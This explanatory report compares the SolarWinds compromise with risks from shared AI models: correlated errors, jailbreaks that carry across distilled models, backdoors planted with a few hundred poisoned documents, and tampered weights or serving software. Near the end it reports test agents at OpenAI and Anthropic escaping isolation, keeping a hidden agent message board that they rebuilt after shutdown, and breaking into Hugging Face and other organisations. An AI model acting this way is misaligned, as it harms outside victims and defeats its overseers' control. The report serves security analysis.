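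The SEC later acknowledged that the company had followed several of the practices the statement described. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC called this an exercise of its discretion and gave no view on whether the claims had merit.

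The case therefore ended without a judgment on whether SolarWinds had protected its systems as it had publicly claimed. A judgment would have settled little for the agencies, because the case concerned what the company told investors. Geer and colleagues proposed lawsuits by users in 2003, which would be a different kind of claim.

The Cyber Safety Review Board never carried out its first assignment, a review of the SolarWinds compromise. According to Wheeler's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, the government set up the board on 3 February 2022. The Department of Homeland Security, which housed the board, instead had it examine a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. Rob Silvers, the department official who chaired the board, told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the board should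 focus where there was more to learn. The department also called the executive order's 90-day deadline unachievable.

In its draft report on the executive order, GAO found that the board had not done what the president had ordered. After the department objected, GAO changed its assessment to "fully implemented". It accepted two other documents in place of a board report on SolarWinds. One was the board's Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside its footnotes. The other was an unpublished National Security Council review, which GAO had not seen, though it had interviewed people who contributed to it.

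Senator Ron Wyden suspected the board had avoided the subject because a review would have exposed serious negligence by the government, whose defences had missed the attack. Silvers' explanation is also plausible, because the technical steps of the attack were well known by 2022. But the published government studies did not examine Microsoft's part in the compromise. GAO told ProPublica it had not contacted Microsoft for its 2022 report because the report was about the effect on the government.

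### Whether it was a monoculture failure

Only 6% of SolarWinds' customers downloaded the altered update, so its customers as a whole were not an Orion monoculture. Large civilian agencies came much closer to one. At least 11 of the 23 in GAO's survey had run an affected version somewhere, and others may have run versions that the SVR had not altered. But Orion needed only a few servers in each agency, so it ran on only a tiny share of the government's computers. The 50% limit that Geer and colleagues wanted to place on any operating system would not have affected Orion.

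The compromise can be called a monoculture failure because the SVR gained so much from a single break-in. By tampering with one company's build system, it got a possible way into thousands of networks and could choose which ones to enter. Without a shared supplier, it would have had to find a separate way into each agency.

A second product would probably have reduced the number of agencies breached, but it very likely would not have kept the SVR out of all of them. If each of the nine agencies had been equally likely to use Orion or a rival product that the SVR had not touched, four or five would have escaped this attack on average, and the chance of all nine escaping would have been 1 in 512. The SVR could also have tampered with the rival product or tried some other route.

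Software diversity would have mattered more if the SVR had wanted to destroy things. GAO pointed out that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. An attacker using Orion to disable networks could have hit many organisations on the same day, while agencies with a different product could have kept working. The shared product therefore explains the potential damage better than it explains what the SVR actually did.

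Other facts point to misplaced trust in a supplier. There was no cascade failure, because SUNBURST did not copy itself from one organisation to the next, and the SVR selected its victims individually. Neuberger worried that the SVR could use the technology companies among them to enter their customers' networks. That would be a chain of separate supply-chain compromises. Skilled people would need time to prepare each one, so the chain would spread more slowly than a worm whose infections double every few seconds.

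Patching also had the opposite effect from the one it had against the worms of 2001 to 2003. Microsoft's patch protected servers from Slammer, but SolarWinds' update contained SUNBURST, so customers who had not installed it escaped. The standard argument for a single platform is that administrators can patch it quickly and consistently, but in this case doing so exposed customers to the attack.

The SVR broke into some victims' networks without using Orion, including some that did not run the software. CISA found that the intruders had sometimes guessed passwords or exploited poorly secured administrator accounts. An agency that had avoided SolarWinds would have blocked only one of the SVR's ways in.

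Artificial diversity would not have helped either. If SolarWinds had given every customer a randomised copy of Orion, each copy would still have contained SUNBURST, because the SVR inserted it while SolarWinds was building the product.

The strongest evidence for the trust explanation is the customers who installed the altered update on servers without internet access. They had the same product and the same hidden program, SUNBURST, as the victims, but it did them no harm because it could not reach the SVR. CISA's conditions for using Orion again also limited what a compromised Orion could do, and none of them required a second product. Organisations were to block Orion's connections to the internet, give its accounts only the privileges they needed and keep on-premises Orion servers from holding cloud accounts. An agency that bought a rival product and gave it the same privileges would have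 been just as exposed to that supplier.

Misplaced trust is therefore the better explanation of the 2020 espionage, though the SVR could exploit that mistake in many places at once because the product was shared. The attack also falls outside Geer's account of national risk, which covers only cascades and attacks on unique, well-known assets. The operators of SolarWinds' build system did not know that it needed the protection of a national asset, and 19 of the 23 agencies had no method even for identifying their technology suppliers.

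SolarWinds responded by adding diversity to its build process. It began to build its software in three separate environments, each with different log-in details, and to compare the results. To repeat the SVR's method, an attacker now has to break into all three and make matching changes. SolarWinds pays for this once, and every customer benefits without having to run two monitoring products. But the comparison can't detect a harmful change to the source code, because all three builds would contain it.

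## Whether different AI models share the same weaknesses

SolarWinds' three builds can all contain the same bad source code, and agencies that use models from several companies face a similar problem. OpenAI, Google and xAI each train their own models, but these may still fail on the same requests. If they do, a second or third model adds much less protection than an agency might expect from the number of suppliers.

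### The two-platform example with correlation

In the earlier example, two platforms each had a 10% chance of failing, and both failed only 1% of the time because the failures were independent. Correlated failure is the tendency of two systems to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Statisticians measure it with a coefficient, ρ, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when two equally reliable systems always fail together. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both systems fail:

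P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the chance that both systems fail if they are independent, and the other term is the amount correlation adds. If each system has a 10% failure rate, the product of the square roots is 0.09. If ρ is 0.6, the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The chance that at least one fails is 10% + 10% − 6.4%, or 13.6%.

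| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The 10% and the 0.6 are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Correlation quickly reduces the benefit of a second system. An independent second platform removes nine-tenths of the risk of total failure, but at a correlation of 0.6 it removes only about a third. For an organisation that fears any failure, correlation helps slightly, because systems that fail together fail on fewer separate occasions.

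### Independently written programs that failed together

Engineers first met this problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes a majority vote. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random cases and found that several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

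The programmers had not copied each other, but some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 20% of requests are hard, and that each of two models fails on half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each model then has a 10% failure rate. Even if the models fail independently on the hard requests, both fail on a quarter of them, which is 5% of all requests. If their failures were independent across all requests, both would fail on only 1%. Shared difficulty alone therefore produces a correlation of about 0.44 between their failures.

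*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. Five coding agents, tools that let a model write and test software by itself, received the original specification. Combining the agents with 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 attempts, of which 48 passed an initial screen of 200 test cases. Those 48 programs then ran on a million random cases. More than half made no mistakes, but at least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

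Most of the shared failures came from one error. The program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions, including some in each of the three languages, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 34 of 52 failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different agents. But none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen failed on any case, so pairing a faulty program with one of them would have caught the error.

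Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on more than 10,000 cases. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173. Voting can't correct an error that two of the three programs share, so the worst groups still failed on 419 cases. The experiment also used only one specification, which is decades old and may have been discussed in the models' training data.

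Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which used 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of completely correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share of the expected gain fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. An agency that has AI write its software therefore gains something by having a second company's model write a second version, but less than half of what it would gain if the versions failed independently.

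### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models, drawn from a set of 71, on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33%. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

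The random baseline makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. People who write multiple-choice tests deliberately include tempting wrong answers, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. The comparisons between models are more informative. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. Accuracy therefore predicted shared mistakes better than a shared supplier did, which is a problem for a government that wants the best model from each of several suppliers.

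In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the most possible beyond chance, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

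Joint failures can become rarer as models improve, even if the models' failures become more correlated, because better models also fail less often. Suppose that two models each fail on 10% of requests, with a correlation of 0.4. Both fail on 4.6% of requests. If their successors each fail on only 2%, but with a correlation of 0.8, both fail on 1.6%. However, a second model's answer is now less useful to the agency as a warning. When one of the older models is wrong, the other is also wrong 46% of the time, compared with 80% for the newer pair.

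Gorbett and colleagues measured how much protection comes from using models from different developers. They had 15 models, all with published weights, judge whether statements were true, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%). With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (8.4%). Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, mostly for reasons other than family. For these models, accuracy was a better basis for choosing a pair than developer.

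The same study offers a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. Suppose that in 10 of 100 such pairs of questions, both models say yes to the question whose answer is no, and that in 6 of those 10 they also say yes to the other question. The test catches those 6. It misses the other 4, where both models get both questions wrong, because a tester who doesn't know the answers can't distinguish this from both models getting both questions right.

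### How much a third opinion is worth

Users of GenAI.mil can put the same question to three models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the panel carries the information of this many independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral about another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, three models would be equivalent to about 1.7 votes, and no number of models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was no better than the best single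 model.

The 1.7 figure does not apply directly to GenAI.mil. Kohli used older models, such as GPT-4o, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. People themselves disagreed on many of the items. A question about the length of a warranty in a contract has a clearer answer, and models may share fewer mistakes on such questions.

Large groups of models can fail together more often than the correlations between pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, from leading ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small, cheap ones. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No voting scheme can recover a correct answer that none of the models gave. Seventeen problems is a small number, though, and a mistake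 in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong on that problem. Later models might solve some of the 17.

The results vary greatly by task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For Claude and Gemini alone, it was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 questions. Those two models performed best in that study, so their low correlation goes against the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

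Part of the gap arises because Spiro measured error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast probability. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if neither knew anything. The tasks also differed, and 62 questions is a small sample. An agency therefore could not rely on a single published correlation for Claude and Gemini and would have to test both models on its own work.

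Choosing models to be as different as possible may do little to reduce shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the most diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why models from separate companies resemble each other

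Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that purchasing officers can no longer treat products from two unrelated companies as independent when both companies train models on much the same public text and code. If that text contains a common programming mistake, both models may learn to make it, and are then also likely to overlook it when checking another model's work. The companies may also use similar training methods or start from the same published weights. Ghanem applies this argument to checks by a different vendor's model, but he presents his full claim, that models which build, defend and test software will fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly.

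In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain mathematically when training another model can help. Training includes random choices, such as the starting weights, and if an unlucky choice causes an error, training again on the same data may remove it. But if the data contains no example of some rare case, all the models may get that case wrong, however many times developers train them. For instance, three models could all reject a valid disability claim of an unusual kind that none of the training text covers. Cohen and colleagues proved their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers, and a language model can sometimes reason correctly about a case it has never seen. Still, the distinction suggests that an agency with unusual work should expect more help from data about that work than from a second general-purpose model.

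Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. This is a cheap way to copy some of the other model's abilities, but it may copy its weaknesses too.

### Doubts about the comparison with farming

Much of the research on shared models concerns fairness and uses the term "algorithmic monoculture". If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone wrongly rejected by the model may be unable to find work anywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when each employer picked its model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. That baseline is unrealistically low, because rankings would be unrelated only if employers chose more or less at random, whereas good employers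 would turn down many of the same unsuitable people.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a quick comparison with crops shows that a shared algorithm is bad. They consider three objections to monoculture, mostly as they apply to hiring. Raghavan helped start this line of research with Jon Kleinberg in 2021.

They reject the objection that monoculture shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though it may be a different 10. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. The objection about people's control over their own prospects doesn't persuade them either, because they think applicants' ability to improve their chances and to game the system can count both for and against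 monoculture.

The objection they find strongest is about information. Several algorithms, each as good as the single one, can together make better decisions and are more likely to give an unfamiliar kind of candidate a chance. But one system that combined them could do at least as well, if anyone could build it.

The arguments about exclusion and about applicants' control concern fair decisions, not security. The reply about the 90 jobs depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so it doesn't apply to security, where one flaw can harm any number of agencies. Gaming a hiring algorithm comes closest to an attack, though an applicant who pads a résumé with keywords does far less harm than a spy. The point about information does apply to agencies because it concerns accuracy, but the evidence on correlated errors indicates a limit to how much a combined system could gain. Hedden and Raghavan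 mention computer security only in a footnote, which says that similar analogies hold there and cites Birman and Schneider's article. They give a good reason to ask for evidence on AI models instead of relying on the analogy with potatoes, but they do not argue that a security monoculture is safe.

### Whether one attack works on several models

Benchmark questions come from a fixed list, and nobody chose them to defeat two particular models. An attacker, however, can try many prompts on both models and keep only the ones that work on both. Two models could therefore make almost unrelated errors in daily use and still obey the same malicious instruction. Conversely, two models that misread the same tax rule may need quite different attacks.

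Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied how many different attacks someone needs to break a given share of a group of models. Breaking all the models in a group of eight could take anywhere from eight attacks, if each model needs its own, to just one, in which case the group is as vulnerable as a single model. In a preliminary experiment on programs that recognise handwritten digits, groups with more varied designs and training took more attacks to break.

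The team then tested groups of language models on harmful requests that the models should refuse. They tested each group before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and again after further training on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks their search needed to break every model in the group.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
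|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Learning from the same teacher made both groups easier to break as a whole. This could be partly because each model had become weaker, so the team also tracked ten small models during training. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of that group fell by 15%, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by about 5%. Most of the extra risk therefore came from the models becoming vulnerable to the same attacks, which security tests of each model separately would not have shown.

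The table also offers some support for diversity. Before distillation, breaking eight models from five developers took more than five attacks on average. This fits Cowan's estimate that attacking a second system takes somewhat less work than attacking the first. The true numbers may be lower, because the team's search could have missed an attack that works on more models.

The study does not show how alike the government's models are. Its attackers could examine every model's weights, but OpenAI, Google and xAI do not release the weights of their leading models. The language models it tested were also much smaller than those on GenAI.mil and ran without a vendor's filters. Nothing in the study suggests that these three companies distil from one another. But an agency that added a cheap model distilled from one it already used would probably gain less protection than the different name implied.

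The evidence on whether AI models make the same errors is much stronger than the evidence on whether the same attacks work on them. Several research groups have tested hundreds of models on different tasks, and nearly all found more overlap in errors than they would expect if the models erred independently, though they disagree about how much. For deliberate attacks, one study has directly measured how many attacks it takes to break a group of models. Other experiments have tested whether an attack on one model also works on another, and their results depend heavily on the task and the attacker's effort, as the tests on traffic signs and Gmail attachments showed.

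Official and academic surveys mostly warn about the risk without measuring it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that if a few similar models power most AI agents, the agents will share failures, security holes and biases, and that overlapping training data could make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments, warns that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other critical sectors at once. It finds little research on how to predict or prevent such single points of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. It suggests that developers may need to combine several safeguards, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring content.

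A different kind of tool may provide a more independent check than another language model. Ghanem recommends conventional analysis tools and mathematical proof for checking AI-written code. A tool that applies fixed rules is not trained on the same text as the model, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same mistakes. But it catches only the kinds of error its rules describe, and no such rules exist for deciding whether a summary of an intelligence report is fair.

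## How a compromise of an AI company would reach its government customers

An intruder at an AI company might reach its government customers by altering the model or the software that serves it. The SolarWinds compromise worked this way in 2020, when up to 18,000 customers accepted an update containing malicious code because SolarWinds had signed it. This differs from a weakness shared by two models, which can exist even when each vendor delivers what it intended. An intruder who instead stole the model's weights and studied them in private would change nothing at any agency. The service might also stop because of an attack, a fault or a government order.

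| Stage | SolarWinds, 2020 | Altered model or serving software | Stolen weights | Service stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the supplier | Never established | Staff accounts, other companies' software or training data | Staff accounts or other companies' software | May need no intruder |
| What changes | Orion's installation files | Weights, filters or serving software | Nothing | Access to the model |
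| Delivery | Signed update that customers installed | Vendor's servers; customers install nothing | None needed | Reaches every customer of the service at once |
| Choice of victims | The SVR picked about 100 of 18,000 | By customer account, or by what the user types | Anyone who uses that model | None |
| Discovery | By a victim, after more than eight months | Mostly up to the vendor | Only at the vendor, if at all | Immediate |
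| Repair | Disconnect Orion and hunt for other access | Vendor restores a clean version; agencies check past work | Vendor changes the model; the thief keeps the old one | Vendor restores service, or agencies switch |

As of early December 2026, there is no known compromise of a frontier model that the government uses, but several incidents that year followed parts of the route such a compromise would take to government customers.

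### Getting into the supplier

SolarWinds thought the SVR might have entered through an unknown flaw in another company's product. AI companies face the same risk. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, as reported in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

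The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. They also reached business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. According to Anthropic, they did not reach customers' messages to the model, its replies, the code of its AI systems or any weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It told federal officials and kept the business software switched off until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

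The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Both have a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral, for example, sells security tools to the government. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report at the newspaper's invitation, thought the problems were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

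OpenAI had a similar experience a month earlier. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI. They used Claude Opus 5 to take over several employees' accounts and then reached an internal code repository (The Hacker News, 2026). They later reported the flaws to OpenAI (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI*, 2026).

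Neither group changed anything that an agency received. But the SVR also spent months inside SolarWinds before it tried to alter Orion, and was much more patient than Cathedral's agents. Catching a noisy intruder the same day is a good sign, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would catch one that tried to stay hidden.

### Why altered weights are harder to examine

The software that serves a model is an ordinary program, so tampering with it would closely resemble what the SVR did to Orion. Specialists can take a suspicious program apart and, with enough patience, work out what it will do, because each instruction has a fixed meaning. Investigators learned what SUNBURST did in this way.

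Nobody can yet reliably check a model's weights for hidden harmful behaviour. Researchers can link some of a model's behaviour to patterns of activity inside it, but they cannot certify that nothing harmful is hidden there. A vendor can detect whether a file of weights has changed by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's, but this doesn't reveal what the change does, and it requires a clean original. If someone tampered with the training data, no clean original exists, and the vendor would approve the weights in good faith, as SolarWinds did when it signed the compromised Orion updates.

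The remaining option is to test the model. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears in one of every million requests. A tester who tries 10,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million for a 95% chance. If the behaviour depends on a secret phrase, the tester may never see it.

SolarWinds now builds its software three times in separate environments and compares the results. An AI company can do this for its serving software, but not easily for its weights. Training a frontier model three times would be extremely expensive, and the random choices made in training would produce three different sets of weights even without tampering.

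In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how little training data an attacker might need to control, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), mixing in documents that taught the models a hidden response to a particular phrase.

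Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough for an attacker at every size they tested. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so a fixed percentage would have raised the number from 250 to more than 10,000. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is relevant to agencies that fine-tune models on their own documents.

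The study undermines the assumption that a few bad documents would have little effect in an enormous training set. It does not show that 250 documents could corrupt a model such as GPT-5.6. The models it tested were probably far smaller than those the government uses. The main test made the model produce gibberish, which is simpler to achieve and easier to notice than subtly wrong advice. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the vendor's filters, and the effect would have to survive later rounds of training.

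### Delivery without a download

Customers had to install an update to receive SUNBURST, but a change to a hosted model reaches agencies without their installing anything. Which agencies it reaches depends on the layer the intruder altered. Agencies that run Terra on Amazon's Bedrock would not be affected by a change to OpenAI's serving software, but they would receive any weights that were altered before OpenAI passed them to Amazon.

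Delays in adopting new versions could protect some agencies by accident. If someone had tampered with GPT-5.6 before its release in July, the health department would have had the altered model by the end of that month. The military version of ChatGPT still ran version 5.4 of Terra on 31 August, so it would not yet have used the altered model.

Some SolarWinds customers escaped because they kept Orion off the internet, so SUNBURST could not contact the SVR. This precaution doesn't work for a hosted model, because agencies routinely send their documents to the vendor's computers. An intruder there would not need a secret channel out of the agency's network. Altered weights are less dangerous in this respect, because a model only produces text, which can do harm only through people who believe it or through tools that act on it.

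An intruder could also be more selective than the SVR. SUNBURST had to reach thousands of organisations before the SVR could choose among them, and each copy gave someone a chance to discover it. Altered serving software could target one customer's account from the start, and altered weights could change the model's behaviour only when a prompt contained certain wording.

Agencies often download the tools that connect them to models. The closest parallel to SolarWinds in 2026 was an attack on one of these tools, LiteLLM, which lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. On 24 March, two harmful releases of it appeared on PyPI, the main public library for Python software. They could steal passwords and other secrets from a machine and remain on it, according to an alert from NHS Digital, the British health service's technology body.

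LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, another supplier's security scanner that it used while preparing releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined the compromised releases after about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's times imply almost three hours. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* says PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, less than five and a half hours after the first one appeared. By comparison, SolarWinds' altered Orion updates were available for more than two months.

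As with SolarWinds, some customers were safe because they did not install the newest version. LiteLLM's official packaged edition specifies the exact version of each component, so its users did not receive the bad releases. The attackers could steal secrets but did not alter any model. But if an agency had bought models from three companies to spread its risk and connected to all of them through LiteLLM, the attackers might have stolen its access keys to all three in one morning.

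After SolarWinds, Anne Neuberger worried that the SVR could use one technology company to reach the customers of another. The LiteLLM case suggests that this kind of attack can spread quickly from one supplier to the next. On 23 March, a message on a security mailing list warned that the attack on Trivy was still spreading. The next day Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, told the same list that the attackers seemed to have used that attack to reach LiteLLM.

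### Who would notice

FireEye discovered SUNBURST because it had Orion on its own network and could examine the software. An agency that uses a hosted model can keep its requests, the model's answers and a record of what its AI agents did, but only the vendor or cloud company can inspect the weights and the serving software.

AI vendors have one advantage over SolarWinds, which could not see what its customers' copies of Orion were doing. An AI company can see how customers use its service if its contracts allow it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). But monitoring a company's own systems is a separate task, and the Hugging Face incident exposed gaps in it.

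Hugging Face runs a large public library of models and datasets, and an agency that uses published weights may well have downloaded them there. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, on machines that were supposed to be isolated and with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company had not planned to release.

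The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and found its published software clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents gained permission to change code in a small number of repositories, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped. Such access can lead to a supply-chain compromise. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI, which said that its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

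OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, the start of an improvised message board.
- In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
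- On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after the server failed, but the people in charge did not know about the message board.
- On 19 July another alert led to a wider investigation.

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the connection to 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found and learned that they were already cancelled. A victim had again found the problem before the company where it began. Ten weeks passed between the first note and OpenAI's discovery, much less than the SVR spent at SolarWinds, but the agents were not trying especially hard to hide.

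OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The failure was therefore largely in coverage and judgement, which OpenAI can correct more easily than a lack of suitable tools.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, the first in April, according to Sophos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reported the disclosure at the end of July. Anthropic had the evidence in its records for about three months before anyone recognised it.

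Customers may also hear about an intrusion long after the vendor does. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging systems, but the public learned of it only in July 2024.

One of the models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to the same family as models that federal employees began using that month. Nobody had compromised it, and agencies did not use it under the test conditions. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Much of the agencies' protection therefore depends on such instructions and software, which an intruder at the vendor could change without altering the model's weights.

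### How quickly a vendor could repair the damage

In 2003, the Slammer worm spread through servers whose owners had not installed a six-month-old patch. A vendor that finds a fault in a hosted model, by contrast, can withdraw the model for every customer at once. It can also block a harmful prompt for all its customers after seeing it used against one. This makes a hosted model easier to defend than Windows was in 2003. But the same control worries some officials, and a federal appeals court accepted in September 2026 that a vendor's ability to influence its models is a security risk.

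Central repair works only if the vendor understands the problem. After the incident of 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had misused and cancelled their credentials. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board, and Hugging Face's troubles began the next day.

A vendor would also need to know which earlier version was safe. If an intruder had stayed as long as the SVR did at SolarWinds, the vendor might have released several models in that time and be unsure whether any of them was safe. Reinstalling clean serving software might take hours, but training a new model could take months.

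Even a perfect repair of the altered model would not undo the work that agencies had already done with it. Russian intelligence could keep reading an agency's e-mail after the agency switched off Orion. Similarly, a flaw that the model had written into an agency's software would remain, and an official might already have acted on a misleading summary. Agencies would have to work out which documents, code and decisions to check, which they could do only if they had kept good records.

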